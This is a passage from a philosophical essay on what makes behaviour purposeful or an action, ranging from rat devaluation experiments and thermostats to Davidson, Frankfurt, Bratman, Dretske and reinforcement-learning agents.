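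This does not show that birds have a nest in mind. *The acheulean handaxe*, which compares stone tools with birdsong and nests, describes how long-tailed tits make a hollow ball from thousands of bits of lichen, moss and spider's web, along with feathers. It holds that they can do this with a small set of repeated actions, some construction rules and some individual learning, without a mental image of the finished nest. A zebra finch's preference for stiff string could be similarly limited. If flexible string kept slipping, he might develop an aversion to picking it up without ever connecting either kind with a roof. Psychologists studying rats devised a way to find out what an animal has learned, not just whether it has learned.

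### How outcome devaluation works

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food seems to press it to get the food. But each pellet might instead have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the lever now triggers the press and the rat need not expect anything. In ordinary conditions, the rat would press the lever and eat in either case.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told them apart by changing the value of the food. The procedure, now called outcome devaluation, has three steps:

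1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive a second kind that comes whether or not they press.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters make one of the foods unattractive. They let the rat eat it and then make the rat ill with an injection, until it refuses that food.
3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenters count the presses.

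Rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to earn by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had learned to avoid a different food. Both groups had been ill, so feeling unwell could not explain the difference.

The test works only because the last step has no food. If pressing still delivered the pellets, the rat would press, get something disgusting and soon stop. Even a rat with only a link between lever and press could learn to do that during the test. Without pellets, the rat has to rely on what it learned earlier. It learned in the first step that pressing brings pellets and in the second that the pellets are bad, but it has never pressed and got a bad pellet. To press less from the start, it has to combine the two facts.

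*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* used a human version of the test, with an imaginary vending machine, to study people with psychosis. Participants tilt the machine left for one snack and right for another. They then learn that one snack is now worth fewer credits, and for a fixed period they may tilt the machine as they like without seeing what comes out. Someone who favours the side that gave the more valuable snack must be remembering which movement produced which snack.

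### When practice produces a habit

In this field, a habit is learned behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Most people have flicked a light switch during a power cut. They know the power is out and they want light, but neither the knowledge nor the desire controls the movement.

Long practice seems to make behaviour more habitual. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were no longer hungry, with the lever delivering no food. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Apparently, a rat has to learn by eating the pellets that they are less attractive when it isn't hungry. This experience had less effect on rats with much more lever training, as one would expect if their pressing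 had become a habit. But in a final study, more of the same experience restored the effect in rats with extended training.

Practice does not always produce a habit. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985), animals still responded less once the reward had been devalued, even after long training. An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation has not necessarily formed a habit, because the experimenters may have failed to make the food unattractive to it. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review, warns that demonstrating a habit is not straightforward, though the definition sounds simple.

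Goal-directed action and habit, in this sense, are both learned, so the distinction between them is separate from the one between instinct and learning. "Goal-directed" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A goose retrieving an egg is goal-directed in the broad sense, since she corrects for the egg's wobbling and tries again when it rolls away. A devaluation test would have to show whether she would stop if getting the egg back no longer mattered to her.

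### Belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's act by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the act depends on both a belief that it causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. They defended the proposal against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

Devaluation tests for the desire, and experimenters test for the belief by changing what the act causes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure called contingency degradation, in which a rat first learns to press a lever for pellets, and then pellets start arriving whether it presses or not. The rat still likes the pellets, but it presses less now that pressing makes no difference.

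Pigeons show why a desire for food is not enough. If a small light regularly comes on before food, a pigeon will peck at the light, even though pecking does nothing to bring the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments in which each peck cancels the food. At first the bird pecks on every trial and gets nothing. Because the light no longer signals food, the pecking dies away and the food returns. The light then signals food again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through two full cycles of this in forty trials. A pigeon that believed pecking lost it the food should have learned to hold back for good.

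Allen and Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a belief, because one can always save the hypothesis by changing some other assumption. They also thought the tests took too little account of how animals live in the wild. Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and gave an example. An experimenter might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change their desire for sugar solution. If the rats worked for the solution just as before, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that their behaviour does not depend on a belief and a desire. But rats do adjust their behaviour when they become thirsty, provided they have already tried both the solution and food pellets in that state.

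Their reply to the second objection matters more for instinct. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so their behaviour there will look rational whether or not they have beliefs. We can tell the difference only where the usual relations between acts and results no longer hold. They add that anyone who wants to credit animals with beliefs must say what evidence would count against the claim, since otherwise a sunflower that turns towards the sun would qualify too. This demand seems right to me, though failing such a test would not show that an animal has no mind.

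A rat that passes both tests acts from a represented goal, the second of the four senses of "will". It has an internal state that represents the food, and when the food loses its value, that state changes and the behaviour changes with it. Rats that can press one lever for each of two foods, and have just eaten their fill of one food, favour the lever for the other. This comes close to choosing for reasons, but it may not involve any comparison, since the stronger of two tendencies could determine which lever they press.

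Passing the tests also doesn't show how much reasoning is involved. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of the rat's brain in which the sight of the lever activates a representation of the food. Hunger or fullness sets the strength of that activity, which biases the model's choice of action. The model relies on a representation of the outcome rather than a direct link between lever and press, but it never reasons that pressing causes food, that it wants food, and that it should therefore press. The tests also don't show whether a rat consciously wants anything, and the same limit applies when they are given to an AI system.

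The obvious version of the test cannot work on a bird building her first nest. It would make eggs less attractive to her and check whether she stopped building, which depends on her having already learned how nests relate to eggs. An experimenter could test for a more immediate goal by teaching a zebra finch to pull one cord for string and another for feathers, giving him all the feathers he would take, and then offering him both cords with nothing attached. If he pulled the string cord more, he would be acting from a goal of getting string, whether or not he knew what the string was for.

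## Does a thermostat have a purpose?

Experimenters who devalue a rat's food are looking for a goal inside the rat. During the Second World War, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose by outward behavior alone. If their definition is correct, a thermostat has a purpose in the same sense that a person reaching for a glass of water does.

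### Purpose as the correction of error

The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work. They were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a target.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only a thing's inputs and outputs. They call active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They think some machines have no purpose. Engineers design a roulette wheel to be random. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards any final condition. People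 can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose built into it. Suppose the torpedo has a microphone on each side, and the ship's engines are louder on the left. The difference between the two readings turns the rudder to the left. As the torpedo comes round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship turns away, the difference returns and the torpedo corrects its course again, which a shell cannot do once fired. Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback, because the error produces a change that reduces the error.

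Feedback can also make errors larger. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but turns too far. It then gets a stronger signal from the other side, swings back even further, and eventually misses. They noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, move in a very similar way when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings wider and wider as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The theory led them to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

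It also removes the old worry that purpose requires a future event to cause a present one. A torpedo steers towards a ship because the present error in its course turns the rudder, not because the future collision pulls it there. A fully deterministic machine can work like that.

The thermostat fits this account easily, since the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees controls the heating, and the heating closes the gap. A blue tit building her first nest fits it less well. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point, and no signals can come from eggs she has not yet laid. The half-built nest could guide her, so a finished nest might be her goal, but on this account the eggs could not be.

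### The missing goal

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The word "correlation" is no stricter. The 1943 paper uses it once without explaining it, and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so a stone that lands in a pond has reached a definite correlation with the pond. Taylor also thought it difficult to identify the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and not to destroy its own motor, because we know what the navy wanted.

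In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he had objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

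If we only want to predict the next swerve, it makes little difference whether a driver or an automatic car is chasing a man. But suppose there is no man on the road, only a shadow shaped like one. A driver who mistakes the shadow for a man and chases it is still trying to run a man down. The automatic car steers by a dark shape, and nothing in its behaviour makes its goal a man rather than the shape.

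People often pursue things that aren't there. They search the house for keys they left at work, and alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone. If purpose were a relation to a goal, or steering by signals from it, these people would have no purpose, but they plainly do. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, and thinks such cases rule out any definition based on feedback alone.

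The natural repair is to put the goal inside the system. Decades before the feedback theory, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* defined an action as purposive when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, and an expectation can exist even when the thing expected does not. Okasha similarly suggests that goal-directed processes in biology may all involve an inner state that represents the goal, whether or not anything is conscious of it. A system could, for example, compare that inner state with its actual state and then alter the actual state.

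This repair gives up on defining purpose from the outside, but it doesn't obviously exclude the thermostat. If someone turns the dial to 50 degrees in a house with a weak boiler, the heating will run all night without the room ever reaching that temperature. The dial setting explains why the heating stays on. If the position of a dial can represent a temperature, the thermostat can pursue a missing goal just as the salmon does.

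### Persistence and flexibility

The philosophers of science R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel also relied on outward behaviour, but looked for a more demanding pattern in it. Bedau sets out Nagel's version in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to things that threaten to prevent the goal. A mammal's body, for instance, keeps its blood at about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, and the concentration returns to normal.

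A thermostat passes both tests, and so does a bird that replaces moss fallen from its nest. But a marble in a bowl also passes them, because it rolls back to the bottom wherever you push it, and hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel admitted that almost every process that restores an equilibrium passes the two tests.

He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

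- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature, which changes the length of the band, both affect it.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the blood example fails, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water.

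Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must bring about the balance, not just the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. Bedau answers that a bowl also has a structure, and that the marble no longer returns to the bottom if the bowl is smashed.

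Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its rolling lacks value, not because it is too simple. A woodpecker benefits from finding a grub, but nothing need be better off when a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl. If an animal's organ of balance contained a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would be good for the animal, and Bedau thinks it would then contribute to a goal. On this view, the thermostat's behaviour has a goal because it is good for the people who want a warm room, while the nest is good for the bird and her young.

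Benefit seems to explain why we treat the animal's marble differently from an ordinary one, but it is an unreliable test of what a system is pursuing. A mouse that goes for the cheese in a trap is after the cheese, even though getting it does the mouse no good. Someone can also devote years to a feud that makes everybody worse off. Benefit may help us identify the kinds of thing that can have goals, but we can't use it to work out which goals they have.

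### A history of selection

Larry Wright, an American philosopher, explained a thing's purpose by its history. On his account, a thing is for some result if it produces that result and is there because it does. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The biological version of this idea is now called the selected-effect theory. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, state it as the view that a trait's function is the effect it had during natural selection.

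This account gives the marble no purpose, because rolling to the bottom never helped earlier marbles to reproduce. It does give the blue tit's first nest a purpose, because her ancestors' nests protected eggs. The thermostat has no ancestors in that sense, but an engineer chose its metal strip because the strip switches the heating on and off at the right temperatures.

The account handles faults better than Nagel's. Suppose a thermostat has drifted, so that it holds the room at 26 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It keeps returning the room to 26, so by the test of persistence that is its goal and nothing is wrong with it. If its purpose depends on why the engineer put it there, that purpose is still to keep the room at 20, and the thermostat is failing.

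But a behaviour's function can differ from its goal, as Wright recognised. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright said their goal is constant light, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps, and the function of the movement is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks Wright got the biology slightly wrong, since the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but he accepts the distinction. It also applies to the nesting bird. Her ancestors' success can explain what the nest is for without showing what she is trying to achieve, or whether she is trying to achieve anything. A purpose of this kind, like that of Aristotle's roots, requires no will beyond blind striving.

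### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three stances a person can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, she works from the laws of physics and the thing's material. In the design stance, she assumes that it will do what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, she asks what a rational agent with the thing's beliefs and desires would do.

The intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from its beliefs and desires, is useless for some things. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's example of a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's physics predicts the path directly. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works. We can predict that it will turn on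 the heating because it "believes" that the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer.

Many philosophers have felt that this makes purpose depend on the observer. Okasha thinks scientists and philosophers may also see agents where there are none, as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film did. He describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey and seem to study the route before they set off. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view, so anyone who credited them with a plan was mistaken about the spiders.

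Bedau has three objections to the idea that a system has a goal only relative to human interest in it. If it were true, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people. Undiscovered animals would have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. And a person who cared deeply about where a marble came to rest would give the marble a goal.

These objections are weaker against Dennett than they seem, because he makes purpose depend on whether predictions succeed, which the observer doesn't decide. Predicting an undiscovered animal by its goals would have been useful if anyone had been there to try it. The spider also fits his account. Once the experimenters alter what it can see, someone who expects a planned route predicts wrongly, while someone who knows the rule about lines predicts correctly. List, who takes explanatory success as a reason to count a system as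 an agent, can treat the result as a discovery about the spider. Observers do differ in how much effort each kind of prediction takes them. A being that could effortlessly calculate the movement of every atom would never need the intentional stance, even for human beings.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They consider a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle may be a device, which has a fixed tendency to respond in a certain way to what is in front of it and to its own last move, or an agent, which is trying to reach one of the balloons by a shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. For each hypothesis, they work out how probable the observed path would be, averaging over all the possible devices or all the possible goals. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely,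 Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In one test, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of that path was about 12 in a million if the triangle was an agent and about 13 in a billion if it was a device. Both probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible paths, but the first is over 900 times the second, so the triangle is almost certainly an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the result was just as decisive in favour of a device.

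An agent doesn't have to be efficient. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked more like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, and then it looked strongly like an agent. Allowing for such changes makes this a better test than persistence, since people often drop one goal and take up another.

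The result depends on which hypotheses are available. The calculation gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, but only because neither category fitted well and there was no third. A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device, but "stay next to a wall" was not among the four goals, and it might have fitted the triangle's movement better than any of the balloons.

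Orseau and colleagues informally judge the thermostat to be a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which takes in a position and produces a move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. So there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a system that only reacts.

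### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system is goal-directed instead of asking whether it is an agent. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, records how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

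1. Choose a goal and the decisions that might serve it.
2. For every level of success that is possible, find the most random way of deciding that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success.
3. Pick whichever of these predicts the system's actual decisions best, and take the average logarithm of the probabilities that it gives to those decisions.
4. Subtract the average logarithm that random guessing would give.

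Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of *p*. With natural logarithms, the score is:

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

If a mouse always goes towards the cheese, the first two terms are zero and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it does so 90% of the time, the score is −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693, or about 0.37.

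| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time, like a coin | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row gets a positive score even though it avoids the cheese every time, because the measure is meant to detect behaviour that is unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so a football fan shouting at the television is not goal-directed towards the result of the match. Scores are also lower for easier goals. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score for the best possible behaviour fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

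The measure depends heavily on the choice of goal. With a rich enough set of possible goals, any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The measure can also confuse two goals that coincide. If a lamp always hangs over the cheese, a mouse that runs to the light scores as highly for cheese as for light, and an experimenter would have to move the lamp to tell the two goals apart.

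Suppose that a thermostat turns the heating on or off every minute, and that exactly one of these options will keep the room closer to 20 degrees. A perfect thermostat always takes that option, so it scores ln 2 (about 0.69) per decision, the maximum possible with two options. A woman who worked the boiler by hand, reading a thermometer and thinking carefully every minute, would get the same score if she never made a mistake. If she got one decision in ten wrong, she would score 0.37, less than the thermostat.

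Deliberation cannot raise her score, because the formula includes only the probability of each option in each situation, not how she chose. Even the marble can get full marks if we call rolling left or right its decision and being nearer the bottom its goal. Orseau and colleagues would rate the marble lower, because they compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare it only with random guessing. Neither method takes into account that the woman by the boiler considered the gas bill and decided that 20 degrees was worth paying for.

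## When does goal-directed movement become action?

A thermostat and a woman working a boiler by hand can produce exactly the same pattern of heating, yet she turns the boiler on in a sense in which the thermostat's bending metal strip does not. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* recounts that Harry Frankfurt described their problem in 1978 as the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. A man who raises his arm does something, but if a nurse lifts it in the same way while he sleeps, the movement merely happens to him.

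### Reasons as causes

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson held that people act intentionally when a suitable desire and belief cause what they do. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. Davidson called the desire a "pro attitude", a term that also covers urges, moral views and anything else that favours acts of a certain kind. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, points out that the man flips the switch intentionally only if his belief is about flipping the switch. If the light also scares a burglar in the garden, the man has scared the burglar, but not intentionally.

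Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on must be a cause of the act, because people can have a reason for an act without acting on it. A woman who visits her rich aunt may be fond of her and also hope for a legacy. Either would make sense of the visit. On Davidson's account, her reason was whichever of the two caused the visit.

A thermostat has beliefs and desires only in the thin sense of Dennett's intentional stance. Davidson's later argument that a creature without language cannot have beliefs would put the blue tit in the same position. This is hard to accept, because it implies that no bird has ever done anything intentionally. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, thinks an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts for them. Her criterion is that an animal that fails to reach an end by one means can try another.

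A language-model agent has language, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects that we do not know AI systems to have beliefs and desires as philosophers have understood them, and takes this to suggest that they lack genuine agency. However, a system could have beliefs without our knowing it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, but notes that language models may also adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. If changing the punctuation in a request to schedule a meeting made an agent choose Tuesday instead of Thursday, its goal of finding a free hour would not explain the choice of day.

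In 1973 Davidson described the most troublesome case for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally.

Something similar could happen to a machine. Suppose a request for a meeting on Thursday is so long that it crashes the calendar program, which restarts and fills the first free hour, Thursday at ten. The request has helped to cause the booking it describes, but the agent has not booked the meeting. So a state that represents an outcome can help to cause that outcome without the system acting on a goal. The state has to cause the outcome in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what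 that way was.

In another of his cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Di Nucci thinks such cases trouble us because the person lacks control over what happens. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to repair the theory in 1994 by requiring, among other things, that a plan within the person's intention guide the act. Di Nucci argues that counterexamples remain, and that philosophers should start from control instead.

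### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, had already taken a different approach in her book *Intention* (1957). She held that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Someone can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that". For example, a man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's intentionally saws a plank, but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. Someone who answers "No particular reason" still accepts that the question applies.

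Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the list says butter and the man takes margarine, he should change what is in his basket, but if the detective has written "butter", the detective should correct his notes. Our knowledge of our own intentional acts is more like the shopper's list than the detective's notes. The climber has no such knowledge of letting go. He discovers that his hand is open, as a bystander might, and can explain this by his nervousness but cannot give a reason for it.

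*Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013) contrasts the more common approach, which tries to explain action as an inner cause plus an outer movement, with one that has Aristotelian roots. It objects that the common approach treats the agent's own view of what she is doing as separate from the action, when it is part of the action.

Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird can have an intention it has no way of expressing. For her, then, a blue tit's inability to explain why she is carrying moss would not rule out an intention. Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that some purposive action involves no awareness of reasons, and building a first nest could be an example.

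The language-model agent has the opposite problem, because it will readily give a reason for anything. If a colleague asks why it chose Thursday, it may write that everyone was free then. But it computes that answer from the text in its input, which includes a record of what it did, so it may be more like the detective reading his notes. If the task specifies Thursday and the calendar shows Friday, the agent corrects the calendar rather than the task, as the shopper would. But a thermostat also corrects the room rather than the dial, and few people infer from this that it knows what it is doing.

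### Guidance and the spider

Frankfurt thought causal theories were wrong to define action by what comes before a movement rather than by what the agent is doing during it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he calls behaviour purposive when an independent mechanism would correct it if something pushed it off course. For Frankfurt, a purposive movement is an action only if the person guides it. A person's pupils widen purposively as the light fades, but this is not an action because the person does not guide the widening.

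A person can guide a movement without correcting it. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and make no adjustments. Frankfurt says the car still moves under his guidance because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so. The climber lacks this control while nervousness is loosening his grip.

Guidance does not require much of a mind. A spider crossing the floor moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider is no longer walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast applies to people, so he concluded that whatever explains it cannot depend on abilities that spiders lack. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions. If spiders do have intentions, Davidson's followers could keep their theory. But we can tell walking from being pulled by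 strings without knowing whether spiders have intentions, which counts in Frankfurt's favour.

It is harder to say when guidance comes from the creature rather than from a mechanism inside it. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* discusses a related difficulty for causal theories, called the "problem of disappearing agents". If mental states cause the movements, it is unclear how the whole agent is doing anything. Frankfurt's account has a version of this problem too, since nerves and muscles carry out the spider's corrections just as they do the pupil's.

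Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, attributes action to whole organisms rather than their parts, and finds agency even in single cells. A paramecium swims by beating tiny hairs, and when it bumps into something, it backs away and sets off in another direction. The whole organism coordinates this movement, which serves its needs. On Burge's account, the paramecium doesn't have to represent anything to do this. Fermín Fulda similarly places bacteria between automata and thinkers, because he considers them too adaptive to be mere machines but unable to respond to reasons in an open-ended way.

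Shivering is a difficult case for this account because it involves much of the body and keeps an animal warm, yet a shivering man is not acting. Still, if Burge is broadly right, acting requires less than representing a goal, and evidence that something acts is at most evidence that it has a will in the weakest sense.

On both accounts, a blue tit who tucks a loose piece of moss back into place is acting, whether or not she has any idea of eggs. The thermostat resembles the pupil of the eye, since a single feedback loop controls it, and there is no larger agent that the thermostat's loop serves. The language-model agent is not an organism and has no biological needs, so Burge's account gives little support for saying that it acts. Frankfurt's account suits it better, because the agent looks for another time if a colleague declines. However, its guidance is limited, because its loop stops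 once it reports that the task is done. If somebody cancels that evening, the agent cannot respond unless something restarts it.

### Plans that last

Guidance explains how people stay on course but not why they decide on Monday what to do on Friday. The American philosopher Michael Bratman took up that question in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he treated an intention as a commitment and not merely a strong desire.

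Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take Friday's train to Edinburgh. She does not keep reconsidering, although she might if her mother fell ill. The decision gives her further problems to solve, such as buying a ticket and finding someone to feed the cat. It also rules out dinner in London on Friday night, even if she would enjoy it. Merely wanting to see Edinburgh would not rule out the dinner, since people often want two things they cannot have together. Bratman thought we need such commitments because we have limited time to think and must coordinate with other people and our later selves.

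A thermostat's dial stays where someone set it, but the thermostat cannot reconsider the setting. A blue tit keeps building her nest for days, which looks like commitment. In Bratman's sense, it is commitment only if she has settled on building and is holding to it. Moss may instead just keep attracting her until the nest is finished.

The idea of agency as rational deliberation influenced AI research long before language models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes how researchers drew on it when trying to build systems that could reason about goals and actions. The paper's own account of AI agents does not require human-like mental states.

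A language-model agent often writes out a plan, and the plan can do much of what Bratman describes. Once the text contains "Thursday at ten, if Maria can move her appointment", the agent has to contact Maria, and it will probably not offer that hour to anyone else. It is less certain that the plan resists reconsideration. The model computes each new output from the whole text, so how firmly it keeps to the plan depends on its training, and an irrelevant remark might lead it to abandon the plan. People also get distracted, so the difference between them and the agent may be one of degree.

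A machine that could recalculate its best course at every step would have little need for commitments, but it might still act. This suggests that Bratman's theory explains how planners with limited time manage their lives rather than what makes a movement an action.

### Why learning might matter

A state inside an animal can stand for something without this affecting what the animal does. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), looked for the conditions under which it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A certain state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, likes it, and a connection forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks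 because of what the state represents, so the pecking is an action.

The thermostat's strip also responds to cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. Similarly, a blue tit's instinctive wiring is explained by selection among her ancestors. When she builds her first nest, nothing in her own life has made that wiring respond to what her inner states indicate, so on Dretske's account the instinctive part of her nest-building is not action. She may still act when she uses something she has learned. The zebra finches that came to prefer stiff string after handling the flexible kind were acting when they picked the stiff string, even if the urge to build came from instinct.

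A program that starts with random settings and learns from feedback therefore has a better claim to be acting than the bird does when she follows instinct. Butlin notes with surprise that Dretske nonetheless wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. Dretske argued that it would have to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

Dennett objected that evolution or design could set up the same arrangement as learning, so it is unclear why agency should require learning. Butlin replies that without this requirement thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this is not a full answer, and suggests that an agent may need some independence from its designer's knowledge. But a foal that struggles to its feet soon after birth seems to be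 acting, although it has had almost no time to learn. Dretske's test is better at showing that behaviour comes from an individual's own experience than that the individual is acting.

### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin accepts that agency requires learning but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training it gives each category a probability, receives the correct label, and adjusts its settings to improve its accuracy. It develops inner states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these states come to produce the output "panda" because of that correlation. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

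In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward and then a new situation that depends partly on what it has just done. It can learn to do something that brings no reward now because it makes a reward possible later. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

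R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program in a game can take a coin worth 1 point or enter an empty corridor that leads to a chest worth 10. Taking the coin or opening the chest ends the game. All the program's estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the program opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it enters the corridor, it gets no points, but the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate for entering rises to 2.25. Its estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so it now favours the corridor because of what the corridor leads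 to.

Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it produces some of its outputs through learning that is sensitive to their later effects. DQN, a program that reached human level at Atari games by learning from the screen and the score, meets this condition. It would still qualify if its makers stopped it learning, because its outputs would still result from its earlier learning.

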